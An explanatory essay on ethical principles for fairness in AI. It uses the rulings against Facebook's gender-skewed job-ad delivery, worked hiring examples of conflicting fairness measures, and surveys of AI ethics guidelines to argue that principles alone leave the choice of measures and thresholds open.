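# Ethical principles for fairness in AI: how abstract they are and whether they prevent discrimination

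## Discrimination by AI systems and what a fairness principle asks

Employers, banks, welfare offices and online platforms use AI systems to help decide who gets an interview or a loan, whose benefit claim an inspector reviews, and who sees which advert. Some of these systems have left women, ethnic minorities or other groups worse off. Since about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents asking that AI be fair and not discriminate. Such a document usually centres on a principle. A principle is a general statement of what AI should respect, such as "AI systems should be fair", and does not specify a test or threshold.

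Facebook's delivery of job adverts helps show what such a principle requires of the people who build a system. Two national equality bodies found the delivery discriminatory in 2025, and the skew arose without any advertiser asking for it.

### Facebook's job adverts

An advertiser on Facebook writes an advert, limits who may see it and picks a campaign objective. Facebook's software then chooses the actual viewers. The British campaigning organisation Global Witness tested that last step and published the results in *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023). It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, paired them with gender-neutral pictures and wording, paid Facebook to run the adverts and checked the results after about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described this set-up in an interview, Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın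 iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The testers asked only for adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and chose an objective under which Facebook shows an advert to the users it predicts are most likely to click on the link.

In France, women accounted for 93% of the showings of an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those for mechanics, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026). Results were similar in the Netherlands, where 97% of the people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women and 79% of those who saw one for a chef were men, according to Ekklesia, a British news site.

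Nobody had specified women as the audience. The software predicts clicks from what Facebook has recorded about its users, and Bannor recalls that Meta, Facebook's owner, accepted at the Dutch hearing that these data include age, interests, location and gender. The software also learns from earlier clicks, and MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains how this can reinforce a stereotype. Suppose women have clicked somewhat more often than men on adverts for childcare work. The software then predicts that the next woman is more likely to click, so it shows her more of these adverts, and her clicks go back into the data. A man who would have liked the job never sees the advert, so the data don't record his interest.

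On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's job ads algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, as Dotto reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found discrimination in a decision of 10 October. It gave Meta three months to make the display of job adverts non-discriminatory, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

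Meta rejected the French decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to Napolitano, Meta argued that its algorithms simply try to reach the people most interested in what an advertiser offers, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. Meta had also told Global Witness that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender.

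The magazine comparison has some merit, since an employer gains little from paying to reach people who will scroll past. But anyone can pick up a sports magazine, whereas a Facebook user doesn't know which vacancies her feed has left out. She could search Meta's public library of adverts, but she would have to know to look there. The ban on targeting by gender stopped advertisers from selecting an audience that way, but the delivery software can still produce a skewed one.

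### Direct and indirect discrimination

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people worse because of a protected trait, such as sex, race or age. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. The rough equivalents in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Recruiter of computer?*, a guide for employers from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), applies the distinction to software. According to the guide, employers are responsible whether an algorithm discriminates directly, by selecting on the protected trait itself, or indirectly, by selecting on a criterion that only appears neutral. The law forbids selecting on the protected trait in the great majority of cases.

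*Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026), a set of course slides by a legal scholar, uses hiring examples to illustrate direct and indirect discrimination. A company that wants to hire only male developers discriminates directly. A company that wants only developers at least 1.75 metres tall discriminates indirectly, because the rule does not mention sex but excludes far more women than men. Similarly, software discriminates directly if its built-in criteria automatically drop women from the application process, and indirectly if it computes a "talent score" that marks applicants down for part-time work, family leave or low past pay.

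The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters in court because direct discrimination is much harder to justify. Under the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, an employer can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages one sex by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. A fire service might defend a strength test this way.

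Both equality bodies classed Facebook's system as indirect discrimination. On this reading, the neutral rule is "show the advert to the people most likely to click". The classification does not fit perfectly, because the French decision, as HCAMag quotes it, found that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds much like direct discrimination. Meta had also accepted that gender was among the inputs. When software weighs gender together with many other data points, it is hard to tell whether a person lost out because of her sex or because of a rule that happened to correlate with it.

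The complainants proved their case without being able to inspect the algorithm. Their lawyers explain in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the tests were enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to refute and failed to. A skewed audience is not always enough, however. According to Bannor, the same tests showed some adverts going more to certain age groups, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

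### From a principle to a number

Under the Dutch ruling, Meta has a duty of care. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary, the company must monitor and investigate how far its advertising algorithm produces stereotyping, and take measures to neutralise it. This is much more definite than "be fair", but an engineer at Meta still could not tell from that wording whether an audience that is 60% women would be acceptable for a preschool job ad, or what to compare the 60% with.

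Specification turns a principle into narrower norms, requirements, measures and thresholds for one use. Each step makes the principle less abstract, meaning that it leaves less open about what to do in a given case. For example, a company that builds a tool for screening job applications may have committed to the principle that AI should be fair. That principle establishes only that fairness matters and that a developer who ignores it owes an explanation.

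A norm narrows a fairness principle to certain people and a certain kind of wrong. The company might write that the tool must not put applicants of either sex, or of any ethnic group, at an unjustified disadvantage. Whoever writes the norm has to choose the groups, including whether to cover age and disability. They also have to decide whether women over fifty count as a group of their own, because a tool could treat women well on average and older people well on average and still treat women over fifty badly.

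A requirement then assigns responsibility for meeting the norm by specifying who checks the tool, on which data and how often, and who has the authority to stop a release. Meta's duty to monitor and neutralise is roughly this specific.

Next, the company has to choose a fairness measure, a statistic that compares how a system treats groups. It can compare selection rates, the share of good applicants that the tool misses, or several other things. It also has to decide what makes an applicant "good" and which records to use to judge this. If it uses managers' ratings of past employees, any prejudice in those ratings becomes part of the measure.

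The last element is the threshold, the value at which the tool passes or fails. The best-known one comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, an investigator divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treats a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb. An employer can still try to justify a selection method that falls below it, and a result above it does not rule out a finding of discrimination.

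People don't always take these steps in order, or notice that they are taking them. For example, a developer who picks a measure because a software library offers it has, in effect, also picked a norm.

### One hiring tool, several fair outcomes

The choice of measure seems to be more than a technical detail for engineers to settle. In a small example, with numbers that Napolitano also uses, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 20 are. The share of a group that has the property the tool is meant to predict is called its base rate, which here is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

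Suppose first that fairness means equal selection rates, known in the technical literature as demographic parity, and that the company takes 30 people from each group. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so at least 10 of the 30 selected must be unqualified. Group A has 50, so at least 20 qualified applicants get no offer. Improving the tool cannot change this, because it follows solely from the number of places and qualified applicants in each group.

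Suppose instead that fairness means equal error rates. The tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups (equal opportunity) and 10% of the unqualified in both (predictive equality). It selects 45 people from group A, 40 of them qualified, and 24 from group B, 16 of them qualified. A qualified applicant now has the same chance of selection in either group, and so does an unqualified one. But 89% of those selected from group A are qualified, compared with only 67% from group B, and a manager who notices may start to trust hires from B less. The selection ratio is 24 divided by 45, or 0.53, well short of four-fifths. To reach 0.8 with group A still at 45, the company would have to select 36 people from B, and at least 16 of them would be unqualified.

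It could also require predictive parity, meaning that a selected person is equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. If the tool still selects 80% of the qualified people in both groups, it must accept only 2 of the 80 unqualified people in group B, or 2.5%, compared with 10% in group A. The selection ratio then falls to 0.40, the same as for a tool that made no mistakes.

| What the tool equalises | Selected, A / B | Qualified people missed, A / B | Unqualified people selected, A / B | Share of those selected who are qualified, A / B | Selection ratio |
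|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (best case) | 30 / 30 | 20 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 100% / 67% | 1.00 |
| Error rates | 45 / 24 | 10 / 4 | 5 / 8 | 89% / 67% | 0.53 |
| Reliability, finding 80% of the qualified | 45 / 18 | 10 / 4 | 5 / 2 | 89% / 89% | 0.40 |
| Nothing: a tool without errors | 50 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% / 100% | 0.40 |

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict is not a quirk of these numbers. Call the base rate p, the share of qualified people whom the tool selects TPR (the true positive rate), and the share of unqualified people whom it selects FPR (the false positive rate). Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified. Then:

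precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

The relation is easier to read as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

If a tool selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, its precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) still depends on how many applicants in each group are qualified. Group A has one qualified applicant for every unqualified one, and group B has one for every four, so the odds that a selected person is qualified are 8 to 1 in A and 2 to 1 in B. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a tool cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never selects an unqualified person.

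Some US courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and found that 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that made COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right about the numbers because they were using different measures. Alexandra Chouldechova considered this dispute in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) and concluded that, because black defendants had a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a score with equal precision for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

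Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) for tools that give each person a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which means that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7, say, are qualified in each group. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. All three can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

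To prove this, let y be the average score of the qualified and x that of the unqualified. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. In group A, where p is 0.5, this gives x = 1 − y. In group B, where p is 0.2, it gives x = (1 − y) / 4. The same x and y satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning that every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0.

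Despite these results, a more accurate tool can shrink all the gaps at once, and a company can satisfy some of the conditions while limiting how far it departs from the others. Not everyone accepts that the conflict is a moral one. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that, of the usual measures, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. If he is right, a tool can violate the others without treating anyone unjustly. Many people reject this view of fairness.

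The mathematics also takes the base rates as given, and much of the disagreement is about them. If only 20 people in group B count as qualified because past discrimination kept the others out of the right schools and jobs, or because the records understate what they can do, equal selection can look like a correction. If the figure is accurate and the job is flying aircraft, few people would want the 10 extra hires. A qualified applicant from group B has most reason to care about the share of qualified people the tool finds, while an employer has most reason to care about precision. Meta's defence also depends on accepting an existing difference, because showing an advert to whoever is most likely to click treats the current difference in clicks as a fair basis for deciding who hears about a job. Napolitano concludes that there is no single right answer, and reports that even the draft European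 standard on bias states that a provider cannot optimise every measure at once.

A developer of a hiring system could equalise selection rates, error rates or reliability across groups and defend any of these choices as fair, but each would lead to hiring different people. The instruction to be fair does not determine which one the developer should choose.

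## What the published guidelines say about fairness

A developer looking for help choosing a fairness measure could turn to the published guidelines. A guideline is a non-binding document that sets out principles, sometimes with advice on following them. Many guidelines came out within a few years of each other. Jessica Fjeld led a survey of them at Harvard University. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled that in early 2018 she felt she was hearing about a new set of principles "every other day". She could see that the documents shared some vocabulary, but she could not tell how similar they were.

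Researchers have compared the published guidelines several times. They have consistently found that fairness is one of the most common principles, but also that organisations use the word to mean quite different things.

### Counting the guidelines

No central register of AI guidelines existed, so Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents themselves. They found 27 through four web pages that list such documents, 28 through Google searches, 17 by following up references, and 12 by continuing to look until 23 April 2019. Of the 84 documents, 68 (81%) mentioned justice or fairness. Only transparency was more common, appearing in 73.

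"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents. It considered only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. Issuers in the US and the UK published 34 of the 84, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 documents that he considered major. Fairness, non-discrimination or justice appeared in 18, tied with privacy as the most common principle. He ignored isolated mentions unless the whole document was very short. To find the documents, he searched Google and several academic databases, followed the first 25 results for each search, and checked the outcome against an existing inventory. He left out documents older than five years, most national ones and most company policies, but kept well-known company lists.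 He warned that the selection leans towards Western countries and excludes anything not written in English.

*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 prominent documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in every one, according to *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023). The theme also covered representative data and inclusive design. The 2020 survey was one of the first to include documents from Latin America, but a sample of prominent documents can't show what less visible organisations think.

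Corrêa and colleagues gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, by far the largest of the four samples. They merged two online collections, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Nearly a third of the documents dated from 2018. The team sorted the contents into 17 principles and grouped fairness with justice, equity and non-discrimination. This group was among the five most common principles. Civil society organisations included it more often than any other principle, in 88% of their documents. Governments most often called for transparency, and companies for reliability.

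The larger sample still came mostly from Europe and North America, which produced 132 of the 200 documents, while Africa and India produced one each. Corrêa and colleagues suspect that their languages and search methods partly explain this. They also note that 17 of the 55 African Union states have data protection and privacy laws, which a search for AI guidelines does not pick up. A country missing from the surveys may therefore have relevant rules in some other form.

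### What the surveys count as fairness

The 81% figure overstates how much the organisations agree. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under "justice and fairness" if it mentioned any of many topics, including equality, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and the distribution of benefits. A company document that promises accessible products and a regulator's document that demands a right of appeal therefore both count towards the 81%.

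The private sector also mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or bias. Jobin and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that discrimination has a legal meaning, so a company that uses the word invites people to compare its conduct with the law.

The organisations also disagreed about remedies. Data protection offices tended to prefer testing, monitoring and auditing. Others proposed technical standards, better public information about people's rights, stronger rights of appeal or a more diverse workforce. These proposals are compatible, but they require work from different people, and a company could adopt one and ignore the rest.

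Corrêa and colleagues found an especially clear contrast between two definitions of fairness. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, defines it as AI providing social and economic opportunities for all, while New Zealand's AI Forum defines it as AI systems not unjustly harming anyone. A hiring tool might accurately reject people who never had the chance to gain a qualification. The tool would do badly on the first definition because it fails to provide them with an opportunity. Under the second, its developer could argue that it has not harmed anyone unjustly.

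In a later report for the Council of Europe (2020), Ienca and Vayena extended the search to 116 documents. They found no principle that appeared in all of them, and concluded that the documents tend to agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree" over what to do in practice.

### Five fairness clauses

The wording of the more influential guidelines shows how much they leave open. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the revised text, the people and organisations that build or run AI systems should respect a list of values that includes non-discrimination, equality, and "diversity, fairness, social justice, and internationally recognised labour rights". The revision added a passage on misinformation but left fairness as one item among many.

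In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, asks for "all reasonable efforts" to minimise discriminatory or biased outcomes and to avoid perpetuating them. It also says that people who suffer discrimination should have access to an "effective remedy".

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for people who work with computers, revised its code of ethics in 2018. One of its principles is "Be fair and take action not to discriminate". The code explicitly prohibits prejudicial discrimination based on 13 named factors, from age and disability to union membership and military status, or on "any other inappropriate factor". But it says only that failing to design for inclusiveness and accessibility "may constitute" unfair discrimination. So a recruiter who deliberately filters out older applicants clearly breaks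 the code, but it is much less clear whether the engineers behind Facebook's advert delivery did.

The 2018 Montréal Declaration, which the Université de Montréal launched after a public consultation, is more ambitious. It states that AI systems must not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination", and that developing AI must help to eliminate relationships of domination between groups. Microsoft's list has a single sentence on the subject: "AI systems should treat all people fairly."

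| Text | Which groups | Which measure | Who decides | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2024) | None named in the clause | None | Whoever builds or runs the system | General call for safeguards, no penalty |
| UNESCO (2021) | Any group that international law protects | None | Governments and whoever builds or runs the system | A remedy should exist, but the clause does not name who provides it |
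| ACM (2018) | 13 grounds, plus "any other inappropriate factor" | None | The computing professional, and the ACM if someone complains | Possible action against the member |
| Montréal (2018) | Social, sexual, ethnic, cultural and religious differences, "among other things" | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | "All people" | None | Microsoft | Not stated |

None of the five clauses contains a fairness measure or a threshold. For example, the hiring tool that makes no errors selects 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. Under the Montréal Declaration, a critic could object that the tool reproduces discrimination if past exclusion explains the gap in qualifications. The company could reply that it has made "all reasonable efforts", which is what UNESCO's text requires. Both could appeal to Microsoft's sentence. They would have no obvious place to settle the argument. Only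 the ACM has a body that hears complaints, but it can act only against ACM members, and developers can build hiring software without joining.

The clauses do rule out openly refusing people because of their religion, and the ACM and UNESCO texts both support giving a rejected applicant some way to complain. Some other guidelines go further. Corrêa and colleagues single out the Toronto Declaration, written by human rights organisations, for explaining at length what discrimination means in international law, while most documents only mention the concept.

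### Fairness as a technical problem

Hagendorff finds it striking that the principles guidelines cite most often are those for which engineers have developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appear in about 80% of the 22 documents in his sample. Engineers can calculate a fairness measure, for example, and large technology companies offer software for this. Problems that require a company to change how it treats people appear much less often. Only three documents discuss protecting whistleblowers, and only two discuss hidden harms such as badly paid data labelling.

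One exception to this pattern is the common good, sustainability and well-being, which Hagendorff counts together. They appear in 16 documents, although nobody has a formula for them. The pattern also doesn't prove that drafters chose fairness because it was easy to calculate. Public anger may have drawn drafters and engineers to the same problem. Corrêa and colleagues mention the 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as one event that may have shifted attention.

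Hagendorff also suggests a more contentious explanation, that almost all the guidelines reflect a calculating ethics of justice. The psychologist Carol Gilligan associated this ethics with men and contrasted it with an ethics of care. Women made up 41.7% of the guidelines' named authors, or 31.3% without four reports from AI Now, a research institute led by women. This is fairly weak evidence, since several documents name no authors and a count of names can't show why a committee picked its topics.

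A developer who treats fairness as a technical problem may read "be fair" as an instruction to run a bias check, and never ask whether the employer's definition of a good applicant is prejudiced. The check also helps only if someone runs it and decides which results are acceptable. Facebook had a tool of this kind, Fairness Flow, by 2018, but when Global Witness tested job adverts on Facebook five years later, they were still reaching heavily skewed audiences.

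The guidelines favour technical problems but rarely explain the technical solutions. Almost all of those in Hagendorff's sample suggest that such solutions exist, but only two contain any genuinely technical explanation, and the fuller one is in a report on the malicious use of AI. Length doesn't seem to help. Hagendorff found no notes on technical implementation in either the shortest document, Microsoft's 75-word list, or the longest, a 108,092-word volume from the engineering association IEEE. In the larger sample of Corrêa and colleagues, only 2% of documents offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a method for reducing bias. These figures understate what a developer can find, because companies often publish their tools separately, but they suggest that a developer who has only the guideline will have to work out the method alone.

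### Ethics washing

Critics attribute vague company principles to ethics washing, which means publishing principles to look responsible and hold off regulation. Jobin and colleagues cite Ben Wagner, who described ethics as an "escape from regulation" in 2018. Hagendorff argues that when an industry writes its own guidelines, it suggests to legislators that it can govern itself and that specific laws are unnecessary. The guidelines can also calm the public while companies carry on as before. His example is the Partnership on AI, an association that includes Amazon, Facebook and Google. He argues that a company can point to its membership whenever it wants to stifle calls for binding rules.

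The surveys offer some support for the charge. Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 98% offered non-binding guidance and 4.5% proposed legally binding rules (a document could do both). But fewer than one in five government documents proposed binding rules, even though governments can pass laws. A company's wish to avoid regulation can't directly explain why so few did, but a government may also want to spare its own industry, or to test an approach before legislating.

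A company's motive is difficult to infer from the text of its guideline, because a sincere company and a cynical one could publish the same sentence. How the company lobbies, and what it does when a principle costs it money, would be better evidence. Google, for instance, withdrew from Maven, a US military project, after its employees protested. Hagendorff accepts this as a departure from purely economic behaviour, but adds that Google may also have feared for its reputation.

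If companies did hope to prevent legislation, they had limited success. Corrêa and colleagues cite a rise in AI-related bills from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The EU, which published ethics guidelines in 2019, has since passed a binding AI law. Companies may still have delayed or weakened some of these laws, but a count of bills would not show this.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned against the opposite mistake in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She argued that people who dismiss ethics altogether confuse moral reasoning with companies' use of it. This seems right, since critics also need a moral argument when a company's system is harmful but legal. Corrêa and colleagues are wary of private companies' influence on the debate, but they allow that many of the companies' promises may be genuine. Even an insincere promise can be of some use, because employees and journalists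 can quote it back to the company.

### Labour standards and human rights in 2026

By October 2026, the largest of these reviews covered 245 guidelines. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets international labour standards, cited it in a working paper that month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026). The reviewers analysed the texts with language-processing software, including large language models. More than 60% of the guidelines discussed AI in the context of work, but fewer than 20% mentioned the ILO or its standards.

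Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, who wrote the working paper, both work for the ILO, so they have a professional interest in the standards they want cited. But the omission matters for fairness, because those standards are more specific than most AI principles. A 1958 ILO convention names seven grounds of discrimination, including race, sex and social origin. It covers any distinction on these grounds that has the effect of "nullifying or impairing equality of opportunity or treatment" at work, with an exception for the inherent requirements of a job. The drafters of an AI guideline on hiring could have started from this definition. It identifies the groups to consider first and covers effects as well as intentions, though it sets no numerical threshold.

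Agustí-Panareda and Samaan also compared the ILO's framework with five widely cited AI principles: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and explicability. They found much common ground on the first three, but no clear equivalent of collective bargaining, because AI ethics concentrates on individuals. As a result, under most guidelines the company that builds or buys a hiring tool chooses the fairness measure, whereas a trade union with bargaining rights could negotiate over it.

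The UN Human Rights Council also turned to existing law in Resolution 63/15, adopted on 6 October. Yuval Shany explains in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* that this was the Council's first detailed resolution solely on AI and human rights. The Council considers non-discrimination, including in profiling, one of the rights at risk. The resolution reaffirms that international law applies to the design and use of AI, and it calls on states to address the harm that AI systems do to human rights. It also supports impact assessments and effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system affects.

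The Council adopted the text without a vote, and its resolutions do not bind states. Shany welcomes this one but thinks it falls short in several ways. The resolution mostly adds to a typical fairness principle a link to treaties that bind the states that ratified them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for example, prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, language and religion. A government that follows the resolution therefore has a starting list of protected groups and a duty to provide a remedy, but it still has to choose a measure and a threshold.

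## The argument that principles alone are too abstract, and the replies

Most guidelines call for fairness but leave developers to choose the groups, the measure and the threshold. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that this makes the widespread agreement on fairness much less significant than it seems. The guidelines resemble an approach from medical ethics, but he thought AI developers lacked most of what had made that approach work for doctors.

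Much of the later debate starts from his paper. Some critics have gone further and called principles useless, while other writers have defended them. The claim that holds up best is that people can agree AI should be "fair" without agreeing on a particular measure of fairness. The claim that principles are useless is much weaker.

### Principlism in medicine

Medical ethics once left little room for the patient's opinion. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, stressed a paternalistic duty to do patients good. Research abuses helped change this. Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid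 harm and be just. In their approach, called principlism, people start from a few general principles, then specify and weigh them case by case.

Suppose a patient refuses an operation he will probably die without. The duty to do good favours operating, and respect for autonomy counts against it. To decide, the surgeon needs a narrower norm, such as "do not operate on an adult who understands the risks and refuses". She then has to find out whether this patient understands the risks. If he is delirious with fever, the norm doesn't apply, and she has to weigh the two principles again.

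In practice, surgeons rarely work out what to do directly from the four principles. According to Mittelstadt, much of what the principles require is already specified in hospital policies and earlier cases, and the principles mostly provide a shared vocabulary for discussing difficult cases. Even in medicine the approach has critics, including K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who complained in 1990 that principles are at best a checklist of issues worth remembering.

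The lists of principles for AI look familiar. In 2019, for example, the European Commission's expert group on AI proposed four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

### What AI developers lack

Mittelstadt identifies four differences between medicine and AI development. One is that doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. By contrast, the customer of a company that sells a hiring tool is the employer, its managers answer to shareholders, and the applicants whom the tool might treat unfairly have no contract with it. People with different interests then compete over what "fair" should require. Hospitals also have budgets to meet, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation limits how far they can put money before patients.

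Doctors have also developed detailed norms of good practice over their profession's long history. AI developers come from many disciplines and build systems for almost every kind of work, so they have no comparable account of what a good developer does. They also get less feedback than doctors, since a surgeon often sees the result of a mistake, while a developer may never learn that a tool wrongly rejected someone.

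In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and review by colleagues are tested ways of turning principles into practice. Researchers have proposed methods for technology too, such as value-sensitive design, which brings ethical questions and the people affected into the design process. But Mittelstadt points out that researchers have mostly tried these methods in universities, where people are more receptive to them than in companies. The methods also can't guarantee a result. A team might have good discussions about fairness and still have no way to tell how far the finished product reflects them.

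The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but the ACM can at most expel a developer, who can carry on building software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical behaviour at work, which found that merely having a code of conduct made no discernible difference. Codes had an effect only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

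This comparison somewhat overstates how well medical ethics has worked. The doctors who ran the Tuskegee study belonged to a profession with an ancient ethical tradition, and Mittelstadt accepts that such traditions haven't entirely prevented abuses. The comparison is also dated, since the EU now has a binding AI law. He had allowed that the approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to regulation with clear duties towards the people affected.

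More importantly, none of the four differences concerns how a fairness principle is worded. A developer with a precise fairness requirement would still have no professional licence that could be revoked and no patient whose interests must come first. Mittelstadt needs a separate argument to show that the principle "be fair" is itself a problem.

### Why agreement on fairness does not carry over

That argument relies on the idea of an essentially contested concept, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s. Reasonable people dispute the proper meaning of such a concept because they have different moral and political views. If two people misunderstand each other because "bank" is ambiguous, one of them can clear up the confusion by explaining that she means the side of a river. But if one manager thinks fair hiring means choosing the best-qualified applicants, and another thinks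 it should also make up for unequal schooling, they may understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Adopting a definition in a guideline could settle the matter, but it would also mean taking a side.

Mittelstadt argues that such disagreement stays hidden until someone turns the principle into requirements. Suppose both managers sign a statement that hiring tools must be fair. The first also believes that equally qualified people should have an equal chance, and so requires equal error rates. The second also believes that employers should offset past disadvantage, and so requires equal selection rates. Each requirement depends on a belief that the other manager rejects, so neither manager can defend their requirement by appealing only to the principle they share.

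The same thing can happen at every later step, such as the choice of groups to compare. Mittelstadt therefore concludes that each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification, no matter how many organisations have endorsed the principle.

This seems right about measures and thresholds, but agreement on a principle can still justify some requirements. On any reasonable reading of "fair", an employer may not reject qualified accountants because of their religion, so people who accept the principle have accepted that requirement too. The agreement does not help where reasonable readings differ, as they do on which fairness measure to choose.

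### Vagueness

Critics who call principles "too abstract" often conflate three complaints: that a principle is vague, that it conflicts with other principles, and that nobody can apply it without facts about the case. These problems have different remedies. Defining a principle can make it less vague, but it doesn't settle which of two clear principles should take priority or supply the missing facts.

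Luke Munn is the harshest critic of the principles' vagueness. In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), he argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated in an industry that largely ignores ethics, and toothless because nobody enforces them. He gives the example of the Montréal Declaration's call for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, which he considers meaningless. AI helps people communicate and do business, but computing also adds to carbon emissions that harm other creatures, and the principle gives no guidance on how to compare the two. He also notes that oil and gas companies promote their use of AI as a contribution to sustainability. In his view, a company can define "justice" to suit a product it has already designed, then claim to have met the principle.

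Björn Lundgren replied in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) that Munn had cherry-picked his examples. People largely agree on what falls under privacy even though they argue about how to define it, and a privacy guideline can build on existing law or apply the strictest definition. A fairness guideline can require developers to choose a measure of fairness, disclose it and show how they tested it. Lundgren relies heavily on one set of guidelines that breaks its general principles into more than 70 requirements.

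Applying the most stringent definition would not work for fairness, because the main measures conflict and none is simply the strictest. Lundgren uses this conflict to defend general wording, arguing that if no single measure suits every use, the principle should express the overall value and more detailed requirements should make developers choose a measure.

Making developers choose a fairness measure answers part of Munn's objection. A company that has published its measure can't quietly switch to another when the results are poor. But Munn also asks who gets to decide what is fair, and under this proposal it is usually the developer. Lundgren replies that disclosure at least lets people decide whether to use the product, but admits this is not a perfect fix. It works especially badly in hiring, where the employer chooses the tool and applicants have to accept it.

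Guidance more specific than general principles can also be vague. In *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (2023), the philosopher Otto Sahlgren examined whether developers can use fairness measures to make decisions. In 2024 he extended the analysis and described an "action-guidance gap", which arises when the people responsible for a system can't use an ethical framework to make the system follow the framework's principles.

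Sahlgren's example is Emily, a developer building a model to predict which college applicants will succeed. Under her framework, she must treat similar applicants similarly. The framework includes a formula for this, but the formula doesn't specify which similarities matter. Emily has to decide whether two applicants with the same grades are similar if one went to a much worse school. If she uses error rates instead, she still has to choose which groups to compare and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

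A numerical threshold would remove this last uncertainty, though Sahlgren calls it a somewhat blunt solution and notes that the right threshold may depend on the use. The complaint about vagueness therefore still holds, but it applies to much of the technical work on fairness as well as to the principles, because replacing the word "fair" with an equation can leave the hardest moral choice unresolved.

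### Conflicts between principles

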